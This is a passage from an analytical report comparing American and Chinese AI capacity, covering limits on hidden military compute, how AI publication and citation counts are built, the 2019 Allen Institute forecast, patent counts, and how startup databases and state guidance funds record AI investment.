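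Announced contracts are a second source. In July 2025 the department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Their combined limit of $800 million exceeds the $535.5 million total of all the priced Chinese notices that McFaul and colleagues found for two years. But a limit is the most the department may pay, while the Chinese figures are contract prices. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee use either. According to The Decoder, CSET researchers think that the United States leads in computing power and operational experience, but that slow procurement and conflicts with companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position.

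Much American spending is secret as well. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and the government publishes that total but not what the money buys. If 2% of that went to AI, it would be about $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the whole Chinese estimate.

### How large a secret programme could be

Although outsiders can't observe a secret AI programme, they can limit its possible size. It needs chips, electricity and specialists, and it must take them from national totals that analysts can estimate. For chips:

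hidden compute ≤ the country's total compute − compute known to be in other use

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told reporters that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the PLA's procurement records. Nvidia was defending its sales to China, but a cluster of that size is realistic and makes a useful test case. The table uses the earlier estimates of 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.8 million in China.

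| Secret cluster | Size in H100-equivalents | Share of US total | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C | 76,000 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 100,000 Nvidia B200 | 250,000 | 1.7% | 14% |

The American government could hide any of these clusters without noticeably changing the national total. China could hide one too, but that would leave noticeably fewer chips for companies that already rent them abroad because of a shortage at home. In a country with only 200,000 H100-equivalents, the H100 cluster would take up half the national supply.

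The limit is more useful for larger programmes. A secret copy of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need about 60% of all the AI compute in China but less than 8% of that in the United States. A Chinese programme on that scale would leave the country's technology companies with too little compute to run their services, and the shortage would be noticeable. The same argument does not apply to a secret American programme of that size.

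Relying on Chinese chips would tighten the limit further. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. A cluster equal to 100,000 B300s would take most of Huawei's output for the year on the high estimate and exceed it on the low one, compared with about 1.5% of American output.

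These calculations set a maximum, but they can't show whether a secret cluster exists. The estimate of chips smuggled into China is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents, so a difference of 100,000 would fall within the error. A military can also rent computing power. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a July 2024 PLA request for time on a supplier's Nvidia chips, and those chips would be counted as the supplier's.

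Electricity gives a weaker limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. That is under 1% of the capacity of China's data centres, but nearly five times what El Capitan uses. Satellites would be able to see the cooling equipment at a separate site of that size, though a government could avoid this by putting the chips inside a large commercial campus.

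Specialists are the hardest of the three to count, because a secret project may need only a few hundred. However, their absence from public research can be noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

### Capability that needs few chips

Limits on chips are weak evidence of what a military can do with a model someone else trained. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but adapting and running one takes far less, and anyone can download the best Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests to use DeepSeek's models for translation, analysing flight paths, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and cyberattack training. In May 2025 one military laboratory asked for 16 H100s, equal to 0.016% of the chips in the 100,000-chip cluster,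 to do research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

McFaul and Bresnick draw a different conclusion from the same records. They argue that restricting chips still slows the PLA, because the companies whose models it adapts trained many of them on American hardware. They wrote in support of tighter export controls, but their argument is sound within its limits. The PLA's use of these models also makes its capability a little easier to judge. Outsiders can test the public model that a unit started from, though not what the unit added, and they can't know whether a company has privately given the military a stronger model than it sells.

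Secret data may be the most important addition. A model that has learned from thousands of radar recordings of real aircraft could identify targets that a larger general model would miss, and training it might take only a few dozen chips. The United States probably has the advantage in such data. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA has struggled to obtain radar signatures for target recognition, partly because it has little combat experience.

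A chip count would also not reflect better training methods. If a secret laboratory found a way to train models with a third of the usual computing power, its 100,000 H100s would do the work of 300,000. The laboratory would still use 6% of China's chips, but a competitor using the usual methods would need 17% of them to match its output.

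## Publication counts and the 2019 forecast of Chinese leadership

Universities and many companies publish their AI research, while armies keep much of theirs secret. Published papers are easy to count, and China is well ahead of the United States on almost every count. In March 2019, two researchers in Seattle forecast that China would also lead in the most influential AI papers by 2025. The forecast was roughly right, but American companies still had the best models in 2026, so it is a good test of what paper counts can predict.

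### How a paper gets a country

To calculate a country's share of AI papers, analysts need a database, a rule for identifying AI papers, and a rule for assigning papers to countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and counts only papers in English. A program called the CSO Classifier compares the titles and abstracts of computer-science papers with a list of 15,000 topics. It looks for exact matches and phrases with similar meanings, then removes topics that don't fit the rest. This method identified about 258,000 AI papers for 2024.

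A paper's country is that of its author's institution, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts toward the United States. If a paper doesn't name an institution, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's other recent papers. Stanford HAI gives one full credit to each country on a paper, as it does for notable models.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors. If four authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of a credit and the other two countries get one-sixth each. Stanford HAI would give each country a full credit, which favours countries whose researchers often co-author papers with people abroad.

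### Papers without a country

The AI Index shares for 2024, 17.8% for China and 7.3% for the United States, look small because OpenAlex has no country for 39.3% of the total. The simplest correction is to leave those papers out:

share among papers with a known country = published share ÷ (1 − unknown share)

This raises China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%.

The correction also explains an apparent drop in China's output between editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave China 23.2% and the United States 9.2% of AI papers for 2023, with 20.7% from unknown countries. Taken literally, the two editions imply that China published about 10,000 fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the world total rose by 6%. But among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2% in both years, and the American share rose slightly, from 11.6%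 to 12.0%. China's apparent decline came from the growth in papers without a known country, which Stanford HAI thinks reflects changes in OpenAlex's records.

Leaving out the unlabelled papers could bias the comparison if their mix of countries differs from that of the labelled ones. Nobody can check this directly, but the size of China's lead limits how much it matters. For the United States to have matched China overall, its share of the unlabelled papers would have to be 27 percentage points higher than China's, for example 37% to 10%. Among the labelled papers, China leads by 29% to 12%.

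In 2023, papers with no country label made up 20.7% of the total but received only 7.5% of the citations, about a third as many per paper as the others. American papers receive more citations than average, so these figures give no reason to think that the unlabelled group contains unusually many of them. The evidence isn't strong, though, because a faulty record can be missing a paper's citations as well as its country.

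### The same share by other methods

Before 2025, the AI Index got its paper counts from outside providers. The 2023 edition used data from CSET, the Georgetown research group, which then covered papers in Chinese as well as English. In that data, China published 39.8% of AI journal articles in 2021 and the United States published 10.0%. China's headline share fell from 39.8% in the 2023 edition to 23.2% in the 2025 edition and 17.8% in the 2026 edition. Most of that fall comes from changes in the data, and some from counting all papers instead of only journal articles.

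Other figures jump for the same reason. The 2025 edition attributes 7.0% of China's AI papers to government institutions and 84.5% to universities. The 2026 edition, which covers the following year, gives 25.1% and 54.7%. These shifts are too large to reflect a real reorganisation of Chinese research in one year.

China leads by every method, but the size of its lead varies.

| Source | Method | Year | China | United States | Ratio |
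|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | OpenAlex, English only, full credit | 2023 | 23.2% | 9.2% | 2.5 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | The same | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| The same, known countries only | The same | 2024 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 |
| Hung | OpenAlex, other AI definition, fractional credit | 2024 | 33.1% | About 11% | 3.0 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET data project | Several databases, English only, full credit | 2019–24 | 25% | 14% | 1.8 |
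| Nikkei Asia's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* | Elsevier data, about 800 keywords | 2021 | 32% | About 16% | 2 |

The ratio changes less than the shares do, because a missing country or a broader definition of AI usually affects both countries. It is therefore the better choice for a reader who needs one number. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, the research company Digital Science found that China's output in 2024 equalled that of the United States, Britain and the European Union together. The AI Index shares are close to that, at 17.8% for China and 18.3% for the United States and Europe combined.

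Leaving out papers in Chinese probably matters most. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched for "machine learning" in Scopus, Elsevier's mostly English database, and found 4,365 articles from China. The same search in Chinese on CNKI, the main Chinese repository, found 10,733. They concluded that the two literatures were roughly similar in size. If China's English and Chinese papers were equal in number, adding the Chinese ones would raise its lead in the AI Index from 2.4:1 to almost 5:1. It is doubtful that this would give a better picture, since few foreign researchers can read the additional papers and a repository may accept work that a good journal would reject.

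The definition of AI can change which country leads. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compares its own results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). CSET found that American researchers wrote more of the highly cited papers than Chinese researchers in machine learning and in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. ASPI found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. Both groups counted papers in the top 10% by citations, but they ranked them against different sets of papers and used different databases, ways of finding relevant papers and rules for sharing credit. In CSET's data, China still led in highly cited AI papers overall, so a country can lead in AI as a whole while trailing in the subfields that matter most for a given purpose.

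Keyword searches are especially unreliable. When Ish and colleagues searched for "transfer learning", an AI technique for reusing a trained model, their results included psychology papers. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends a classifier trained on the subject labels of a preprint site, because the other methods it tested missed more papers from important AI conferences.

### The Allen Institute's forecast

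By 2019, China's lead in the number of AI papers was well known, as was the objection that its papers were cited relatively little on average. Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* reported that China published about 41,000 AI papers from 2011 to 2015, compared with about 25,500 from the United States, but ranked only 34th in the world by average citation impact. Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wanted to know whether China was also catching up in the most-cited papers.

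Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, took AI papers published up to 2018 from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database that Microsoft ran at the time, and calculated each country's share of the most-cited papers in each year. The American share of the top 10% had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, and China's had risen to 26.5%. They then fitted a straight line to each country's share over the last five years and extended the lines. They projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

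The database didn't give each institution's country in a usable form, so Cady and Etzioni guessed it. They counted an institution as American if its website ended in .com or .edu. They counted it as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name included "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven names of places or universities, such as Beijing, Wuhan, Tsinghua or Xidian. They also counted any paper written in Simplified Chinese as Chinese.

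These rules were more thorough for China than for the United States. They missed American government laboratories (.gov) and nonprofits (.org), including the Allen Institute. But they also counted Alibaba as American because its site ends in .com. Cady and Etzioni found this last error small, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had a .com affiliation. They also noticed that Microsoft Research Asia, a well-known laboratory in Beijing, was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions, and suspected a fault in the database.

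Small errors could have moved the forecast dates. If the rules missed 5% of the American papers in the top 10%, the true American share in 2018 was about 30.5%, and the gap was 4 points instead of 2.5. The gap between the fitted lines was shrinking by one to two points a year, so they would have crossed about a year later.

Extrapolating in a straight line was also risky. In Hung's data, which come from the successor to Microsoft's database, China's share of all AI papers rose from 18.3% in 2005 to 28.7% in 2010. A straight line through those two points would have reached 39% in 2015, but the actual share that year was 17.0%. Other evidence available in 2019 also gave reason for caution. Ish and colleagues found that China's output of English-language AI papers grew by about 34% a year until it matched the American total around 2008. After that it grew by only about 8% a year, slightly slower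 than the American total.

### How the three dates turned out

No later study reports on the most-cited 50% of papers, so the 2019 date can only be checked indirectly. By Cady and Etzioni's count, China had published more AI papers than the United States since 2006. If it also led in the top 10% by 2019, it almost certainly led in the top half. This was the easiest of the three dates to get right, since the forecast came out in March 2019.

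The forecast was right that China would lead in top-10% papers by 2020, but China probably took the lead earlier than predicted. Nikkei Asia's study with Elsevier dates the change to 2019, and CSET dates it to 2016, two years before the last year in Cady and Etzioni's data. The two sources give similar leads for 2021. Nikkei Asia reports that China had about 70% more top-10% papers than the United States that year. CSET found that joint American and Chinese papers made up 28% of the American total and about 17% of the Chinese total, which implies that China's total was about 1.65 times the American one.

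In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg uses OpenAlex data and also finds China ahead in the top 10% of AI articles by citations up to 2022, the latest year whose papers have had three years to collect citations. This fits CSET's earlier finding that China had half as many papers as the United States in the top 5% in 2010 and was level with it in 2019.

The boldest part of the forecast, that China would lead in the top 1% of papers by 2025, is also the hardest to score. In September 2021 forecasters began predicting almost the same thing, the ratio of Chinese to American papers in the top 1%. Four months later the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), which ran the question, cancelled it because the dataset was no longer available. Microsoft had retired its academic database at the end of 2021, so nobody can repeat the original calculation with later papers.

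The closest substitute is the AI Index's list of each year's 100 most-cited papers. The list is much more selective than the top 1%, which would be about 2,600 AI papers for 2024.

| Year of publication | American papers in the top 100 | Chinese papers in the top 100 | American lead | Papers by industry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 | 17 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 | 19 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 | 7 |
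| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 | 6 |

The United States still led this list in 2024, but the two sources use different definitions of "China". Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in the 2024 top 100, while Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong's institutions as Chinese. Under their definition, China would have between 41 and 56 papers, depending on how many of the 15 also had a mainland author. If nine or fewer did, China had already passed the American total of 46.

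Other measures conflict on which country leads in high-impact research. Hung puts China at about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025 and the United States at 13% to 14%, which would make the forecast right by a wide margin. But papers from 2025 had been out for only months when Hung did the analysis. Hung also finds that Chinese papers have received more citations on average than American ones since about 2018, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's averages for 2019 to 2024 are 33.9 citations per American article and 22.3 per Chinese one. The Observatory's figures deserve more weight because it publishes its counts and definitions alongside the averages. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* puts the United States slightly ahead in top journals in 2024, with 42.9% of citations to AI papers to China's 40.2%.

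The 2025 date was therefore either right or a year or two early, depending on how many more citations the 2025 papers collect and how analysts treat Hong Kong. That is a good result for a six-year forecast from five data points. The direction of change was also less obvious than it seems now, because a forecaster who assumed constant shares after 2018 would have got all three dates wrong.

### What the citations measure

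A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, not necessarily that the paper is good. Researchers also tend to cite people in their own country. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers received 35% of their citations from outside China. Some domestic citation is expected, since a country that writes a fifth of the world's AI papers would supply a fifth of the citations even if authors ignored nationality. But the domestic share for these papers was 65%, about three times that.

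Rapid growth in China's output affects the forecast because new Chinese papers cite earlier Chinese papers, which pushes more of the earlier ones into the most-cited 10% even if the quality of the work hasn't improved. Cady and Etzioni knew about this problem and planned to study it. CSET found that American papers kept a lead in citations from abroad, so a ranking based only on foreign citations would have shown China overtaking the United States later.

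Paper mills are a cruder problem because they inflate both paper and citation counts. These businesses sell fabricated or plagiarised papers to researchers who need publications for a job or promotion, and some also sell citations. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals, many by authors in China, and closed several of the worst-affected, including one on computational intelligence.

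Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI papers that come from paper mills, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to erase China's lead. China leads by 2.4 to 1 in volume, so the two countries would be level only if about 59% of China's AI papers were fake and no American ones were. For the top 10% in 2021, where China led by about 1.7 to 1, the figure is 41%. Neither share is plausible. Fraud could much more easily have changed the date when China took the lead, because the totals were then nearly equal and a few hundred bought citations could have decided the order.

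Defenders of citation measures have good replies. Cady and Etzioni pointed out that citations take years to arrive, so a count favours the established leader and probably understated China's rise. Researchers can also correct for differences in how often fields cite. Physics World's *China overtakes the US in terms of research quality, finds study* describes an analysis that did this for all the sciences together and found that China passed the European Union by 2015 and the United States in 2019.

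Another reply is that measures that don't rely on academic citations support the same conclusion. Conference reviewers judge papers before others have had much time to cite them, and China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, according to CSET. Yicai Global reports that by 2024 Chinese research accounted for 41.6% of the citations of AI research in patents, government policies and clinical trials. Paper mills have little influence over citations in government policies and clinical trials.

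Much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI research came from papers without foreign co-authors. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, however, CSET found that 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of its purely domestic ones. CSET defines "highly cited" as the top tenth of papers, so 10% is the average rate.

These replies support the direction of the trend better than its dates. The American share of the 13 conferences was still 51% in 2019, the year China took the lead in highly cited papers according to Elsevier's data. The United States was also firmly ahead in best-paper awards, which Cady and Etzioni also examined.

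### Patents

Patent counts exaggerate China's position more than paper counts do. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, but American patents drew 51.9% of all citations from later patents between 2010 and 2024, compared with 29.8% for Chinese ones. About 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations ten years after publication, against 19% of American ones. Patent offices apply different standards, so a Chinese and an American grant may not represent the same amount of invention. Citation counts are also imperfect. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and older patents have had longer to collect citations, which favors the United States because its share of grants peaked in 2015. Ownership distorts the figures for small countries. Luxembourg ranks second for AI patents per person, ahead of China, the United States and Japan,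 probably because foreign companies register patents to subsidiaries there.

### From papers to models

Some journalists read the 2019 forecast as a forecast about AI in general. MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* limited the claim to research, but AI Business ran the headline *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019). If "AI" means frontier capability, that headline was wrong, since the five years ended in March 2024 and the best released Chinese models were still three to eight months behind the American ones in 2026.

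A lead of a few months is small, though, and the paper trends did identify the one country that would come close to the United States. They were much less useful for other countries. India published about 187,000 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, more than Britain and Germany combined, but it has no model near the frontier. South Korea published about 48,000 and had five notable models in 2025. India's articles averaged 11.4 citations and South Korea's 24.6, so citations per article would have been a slightly better indicator than the number of papers.

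The link between papers and models has weakened because leading companies publish less. Industry built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, but the number of top-100 papers written by industry alone fell from 19 for 2022 to 6 for 2024. Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories publish less often or give fewer details. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited AI publications of 2023, but it omitted the model's size and training method.

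This secrecy probably accounts for part of the American decline in the top 100. Between 2021 and 2024 the American total fell by 18 papers, and the number of papers written solely by industry fell by 11. If all 11 were American, secrecy would explain about 60% of the fall. China's total stayed at 33 or 34 until 2023, so until then the gap narrowed mainly because the United States had fewer papers on the list. A forecaster who extended these trends would be treating the effect of American secrecy as a decline in American capability.

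The number of papers a company publishes is now a poor guide to its work on building models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's list of the top ten companies by articles published from 2019 to 2024 includes State Grid, China's state-owned electricity distributor, with 1,834 articles, ahead of Baidu, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not on the list. State Grid uses AI to predict demand for power and find faults, so its articles are better evidence of AI adoption in one industry than of frontier capability.

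The topics of the papers would have been a better guide than their number. CSET compared papers up to 2019 and found that American researchers were unusually strong in new deep-learning methods such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. China was strong in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry. In 2021, a reader of those findings who guessed that large language models would become important would have expected an American lead. But using topics this way requires guessing correctly which methods will matter, and few people had done so when Cady and Etzioni published their forecast.

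Companies in any country can also use published research. An American company can use a method from Beijing as soon as the paper appears, and Chinese companies have built their models on the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A country's share of papers therefore measures how much it contributes to knowledge that everyone can use. To turn that knowledge into a leading model, a company also needs chips, money and unpublished know-how, which bibliographic databases do not record.

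Papers are more useful as a sign of capacity, because a country with many authors has many trained people. Counting those people directly would be better, but the available counts aren't comparable. The AI Index reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, using one company's data, which leave out China. Times Higher Education cites Digital Science's figure of 30,000 active AI researchers in China. These figures would give the United States seven times as many researchers as China, even though China publishes more than twice as many papers. The American figure includes people who release datasets and models, while the Chinese one covers only active researchers, so the comparison is almost useless for judging which country has more skilled people.

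## Startup databases and the gap between American and Chinese investment

Money is another part of capacity, and the United States leads China by a wide margin, probably between 5 and 13 to 1 in 2025 after corrections. The AI Index's ratio for private investment that year is 23 to 1 ($285.9 billion to $12.4 billion), but it covers only what outside investors pay into startups and misses much of the money behind Chinese AI.

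### How the figure is compiled

Stanford HAI gets its investment data from Quid, a company that analyses business records. Stanford HAI says Quid searches the descriptions and websites of more than 8 million companies for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2015 (the report's main text says 2013), then adds up their private placements, which are sales of new shares or debt to selected investors. Most of the deal records come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid fills gaps with data from Crunchbase, a website that tracks startups.

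Each of these choices affects the total. A payments startup that mentions AI on its website has all its funding counted, even if AI is a minor feature of its product. Startups have good reason to add the label, so some of the 71% rise in newly funded AI companies in 2025 may come from relabelling. The search terms are in English, so a Chinese company with a profile only in Chinese could be missing. Because private placements include debt, a loan to a company that builds AI data centres can count as AI investment.

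Investment appears to be assigned to the country where the company is headquartered, regardless of who supplied the money. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 therefore counts as American, although Japan's SoftBank led it. By contrast, the OECD's table of AI investment by industry assigns deals to the investor's country, as Bertamini and colleagues note.

Funding rounds with no disclosed amount add nothing to the total. Stanford HAI lists 5,505 investment events in 2025, and 324 of them have no disclosed amount. Its average of $66.5 million per event is the total of $344.7 billion divided by the other 5,181 events.

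### A few giant rounds

OpenAI's $40 billion round was worth more than three times all the private AI investment that Quid recorded in China that year. Anthropic's $13 billion round in September also exceeded the Chinese total. Without the OpenAI round, the ratio of American to Chinese investment would have been 20 to 1.

Only 28 of the 5,505 events exceeded $1 billion, but they probably accounted for more than half of the money. Stanford HAI groups the smaller rounds by size without giving totals, so an estimate requires assuming an average for each group. If rounds under $50 million averaged $10 million, and the three larger groups averaged $70 million, $200 million and $700 million, all the rounds below $1 billion would add up to about $149 billion. The 28 largest would then account for the remaining $196 billion, or 57%.

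Very large funding rounds make the ratio of American to Chinese investment jump from year to year. The figures below for earlier periods come from Stanford HAI's growth rates and its totals since 2013.

| Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2024 | $471 billion | $119 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 2024 | $110 billion | $9.4 billion | 12 to 1 |
| 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
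| 2013 to 2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 6 to 1 |

The ratio nearly doubled in one year, and 2025 alone accounts for 38% of the American total since 2013. The cumulative ratio of 6 to 1 better measures how much money has built up each country's AI industry, while the one-year ratio of 23 to 1 is more useful for judging what companies can afford to build next.

The concentration increased in 2026. KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion of venture capital worldwide across all industries in the first quarter, more than $206 billion of it in ten rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion. Databases disagree even about rounds this large. The research firm CB Insights put the quarter's total at $285.5 billion and xAI's funding at $7.5 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Hits Record Highs in Q1 2026 as AI Dominance Continues*.

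### Testing the databases against real contracts

Researchers can test a startup database if investors show them the original contracts. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2002), in *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?*, obtained documents for 143 financings of 98 companies and checked whether those financings appeared in the two main databases of the time, Venture Economics and VentureOne. Each database was missing about 15% of the rounds. They were missing a larger share of the money, with only 70% and 78% of the $1.14 billion that investors had committed.

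The recorded amounts were right on average but often wrong for individual deals. In more than a tenth of ordinary rounds, they were off by at least 25%. The databases were less accurate for rounds in which investors pay part of the money at the start and the rest when the company reaches agreed goals. For these, VentureOne typically listed 63% more than the company had first received. Some recent AI rounds are also paid in instalments, which may be why KPMG and CB Insights disagree about xAI.

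In a larger test, Retterath and Braun's *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* checked eight databases against 339 verified funding rounds at 108 mostly European companies. Larger rounds were more likely to be included and, when included, more likely to have their size listed. VentureSource (the later name of VentureOne's database), PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage.

Databases can also differ widely on the same companies. Kaplan and Lerner (2017), in *Venture Capital Data*, reviewed a comparison of 173 companies that appeared in both long-established databases. One listed 592 funding rounds for them and the other listed 857. Only 13 rounds matched on date, amount, number of investors and valuation.

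The bias towards large rounds makes the American lead look bigger, because American rounds are larger, but it has only a modest effect on the ratio. According to Bertamini and colleagues, very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Suppose that share holds for the United States, that it is 50% in China, and that a database contains all the very large deals but only half the money in smaller ones. The database would cover 86.5% of American investment and 75% of Chinese investment, so a true ratio of 20 to 1 would appear as 23 to 1. The bias distorts counts of companies more, since they give a small round the same weight as a large one.

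None of these tests covers many Chinese deals, and there are reasons to expect worse coverage of them. Kaplan and Lerner describe Capital IQ as one of several databases that typically draw on fund investors' disclosures, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and other public records. A Chinese startup that raises yuan from Chinese investors usually makes no American filing. Such deals have become more common. The share of Chinese venture deal value that involved a foreign investor fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. If databases learn of many Chinese deals from foreign investors, their coverage of China has probably fallen too, and part of the decline in recorded Chinese funding would be due to missing deals.

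### Other counts of Chinese funding

PitchBook, an American data company, gives a figure close to Quid's. Fortune, citing PitchBook's research, reports that Chinese AI companies have raised $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, down from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021. Tng and George (2026) write in the PitchBook note, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, that AI has held up better than the rest of China's venture market.

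Chinese sources give much higher totals. Zero2IPO, a Beijing research firm that tracks venture capital and private equity, counted more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in funding for AI startups in the first quarter of 2026, according to OODA Loop. That was 185% more than a year earlier, so its count for the first quarter of 2025 was about 39 billion yuan, or $5.7 billion. At that rate, the total for 2025 would be about $22 billion, nearly twice the AI Index figure. Funding probably grew during the year, which would make the total higher.

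The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It puts the city's share at over 30% of the national total for the first half of 2026, which implies roughly 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) for the whole country. The city does not define "financing", which could include loans or stock-market listings, so the number is weaker evidence than Zero2IPO's.

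| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid, in the AI Index | Private placements in AI companies | 2025 | $12.4 billion |
| PitchBook | AI deals | Each year since 2024 | $10 billion to $11 billion |
| Zero2IPO, worked back from growth | AI startups' funding | First quarter of 2025 | $5.7 billion |
| Zero2IPO | AI startups' funding | First quarter of 2026 | $16.2 billion |
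| Beijing government, worked out from the city's share | AI "financing" | First half of 2026 | About $44 billion |

Much of the difference probably arises because the sources find different deals. Wang reports that Chinese startups building AI-controlled robots raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 rounds in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than half of what Quid recorded for all Chinese AI in the full year. The AI Index also lists only 161 newly funded AI companies in China, fewer than the 172 in Britain. Some of the 610 rounds went to companies that had raised money before, and Quid may not class every robot maker as an AI company. But 161 is still hard to believe when one branch of the industry had 610 rounds.

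Chinese databases have their own biases. Researchers who used Zero2IPO's data on state funds warned that it may favour high-profile and successful deals. Zero2IPO also sells data on Chinese venture capital, so it has some interest in defining venture capital broadly. Its figures can't be averaged with PitchBook's, because the two cover different sets of companies. Zero2IPO's are the better basis for estimating China's total, because the company mainly tracks the Chinese market.

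### DeepSeek's missing money

DeepSeek built one of China's leading families of models without appearing in the investment totals. It had been "funded entirely from the balance sheet of High-Flyer", a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*, describe the source as Liang's personal wealth. Either way, the company had no outside investors, so it could not meet Quid's requirement of $1.5 million in recorded funding.

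In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, equal to 60% of all the private investment that the AI Index recorded in China in 2025. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Investment totals left out the money he had previously given DeepSeek through his hedge fund, but they can include his full contribution to a funding round. A database that includes the whole round will therefore show a jump in Chinese investment that is partly a change in how Liang funds DeepSeek.

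The deal also shows how databases learn about private companies. In April, DeepSeek was reportedly planning to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder. It ended up raising about 25 times that amount. Public confirmation came in July from Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had invested through a private-equity fund. Its disclosure gave the amount and a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). If every investor had been private, outsiders would have had only anonymous accounts.

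Later funding is less clear. In July DeepSeek was seeking at least another 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), but Fortune (2026) reported doubts about whether the deal would go ahead. The research firm Sacra cites a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October at a valuation of $90 billion. If that is right, the company has raised $23.3 billion in 2026, almost twice the AI Index's 2025 total for all of China, but a figure this large needs better support than one database entry.

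DeepSeek's absence accounts for little of the 23-to-1 gap. Nobody outside the company knows what High-Flyer spent on it in 2025, but adding $1 billion would have lowered the ratio only to 21 to 1. The omission matters more to anyone using investment data to find companies worth watching. Before 2026, ranking startups by funding would have put DeepSeek below hundreds that are now little known.

### State money and the $912 billion

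China's national and local governments run venture funds, usually called guidance funds, that buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. The best-known figure for these funds, $912 billion, comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). It is the total capital of 1,863 government funds in all industries by mid-2023, so it does not measure spending on AI.

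The funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They put 73% of their money into other funds instead of directly into businesses, so Beraja and colleagues had to trace it. They followed each fund's holdings through up to four layers of ownership in China's company registry and linked more than 90% of the money to operating businesses. They identified AI firms by keywords in each firm's registered line of business. The keywords include "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so the list is much broader than Quid's four terms and could match a maker of ordinary factory equipment.

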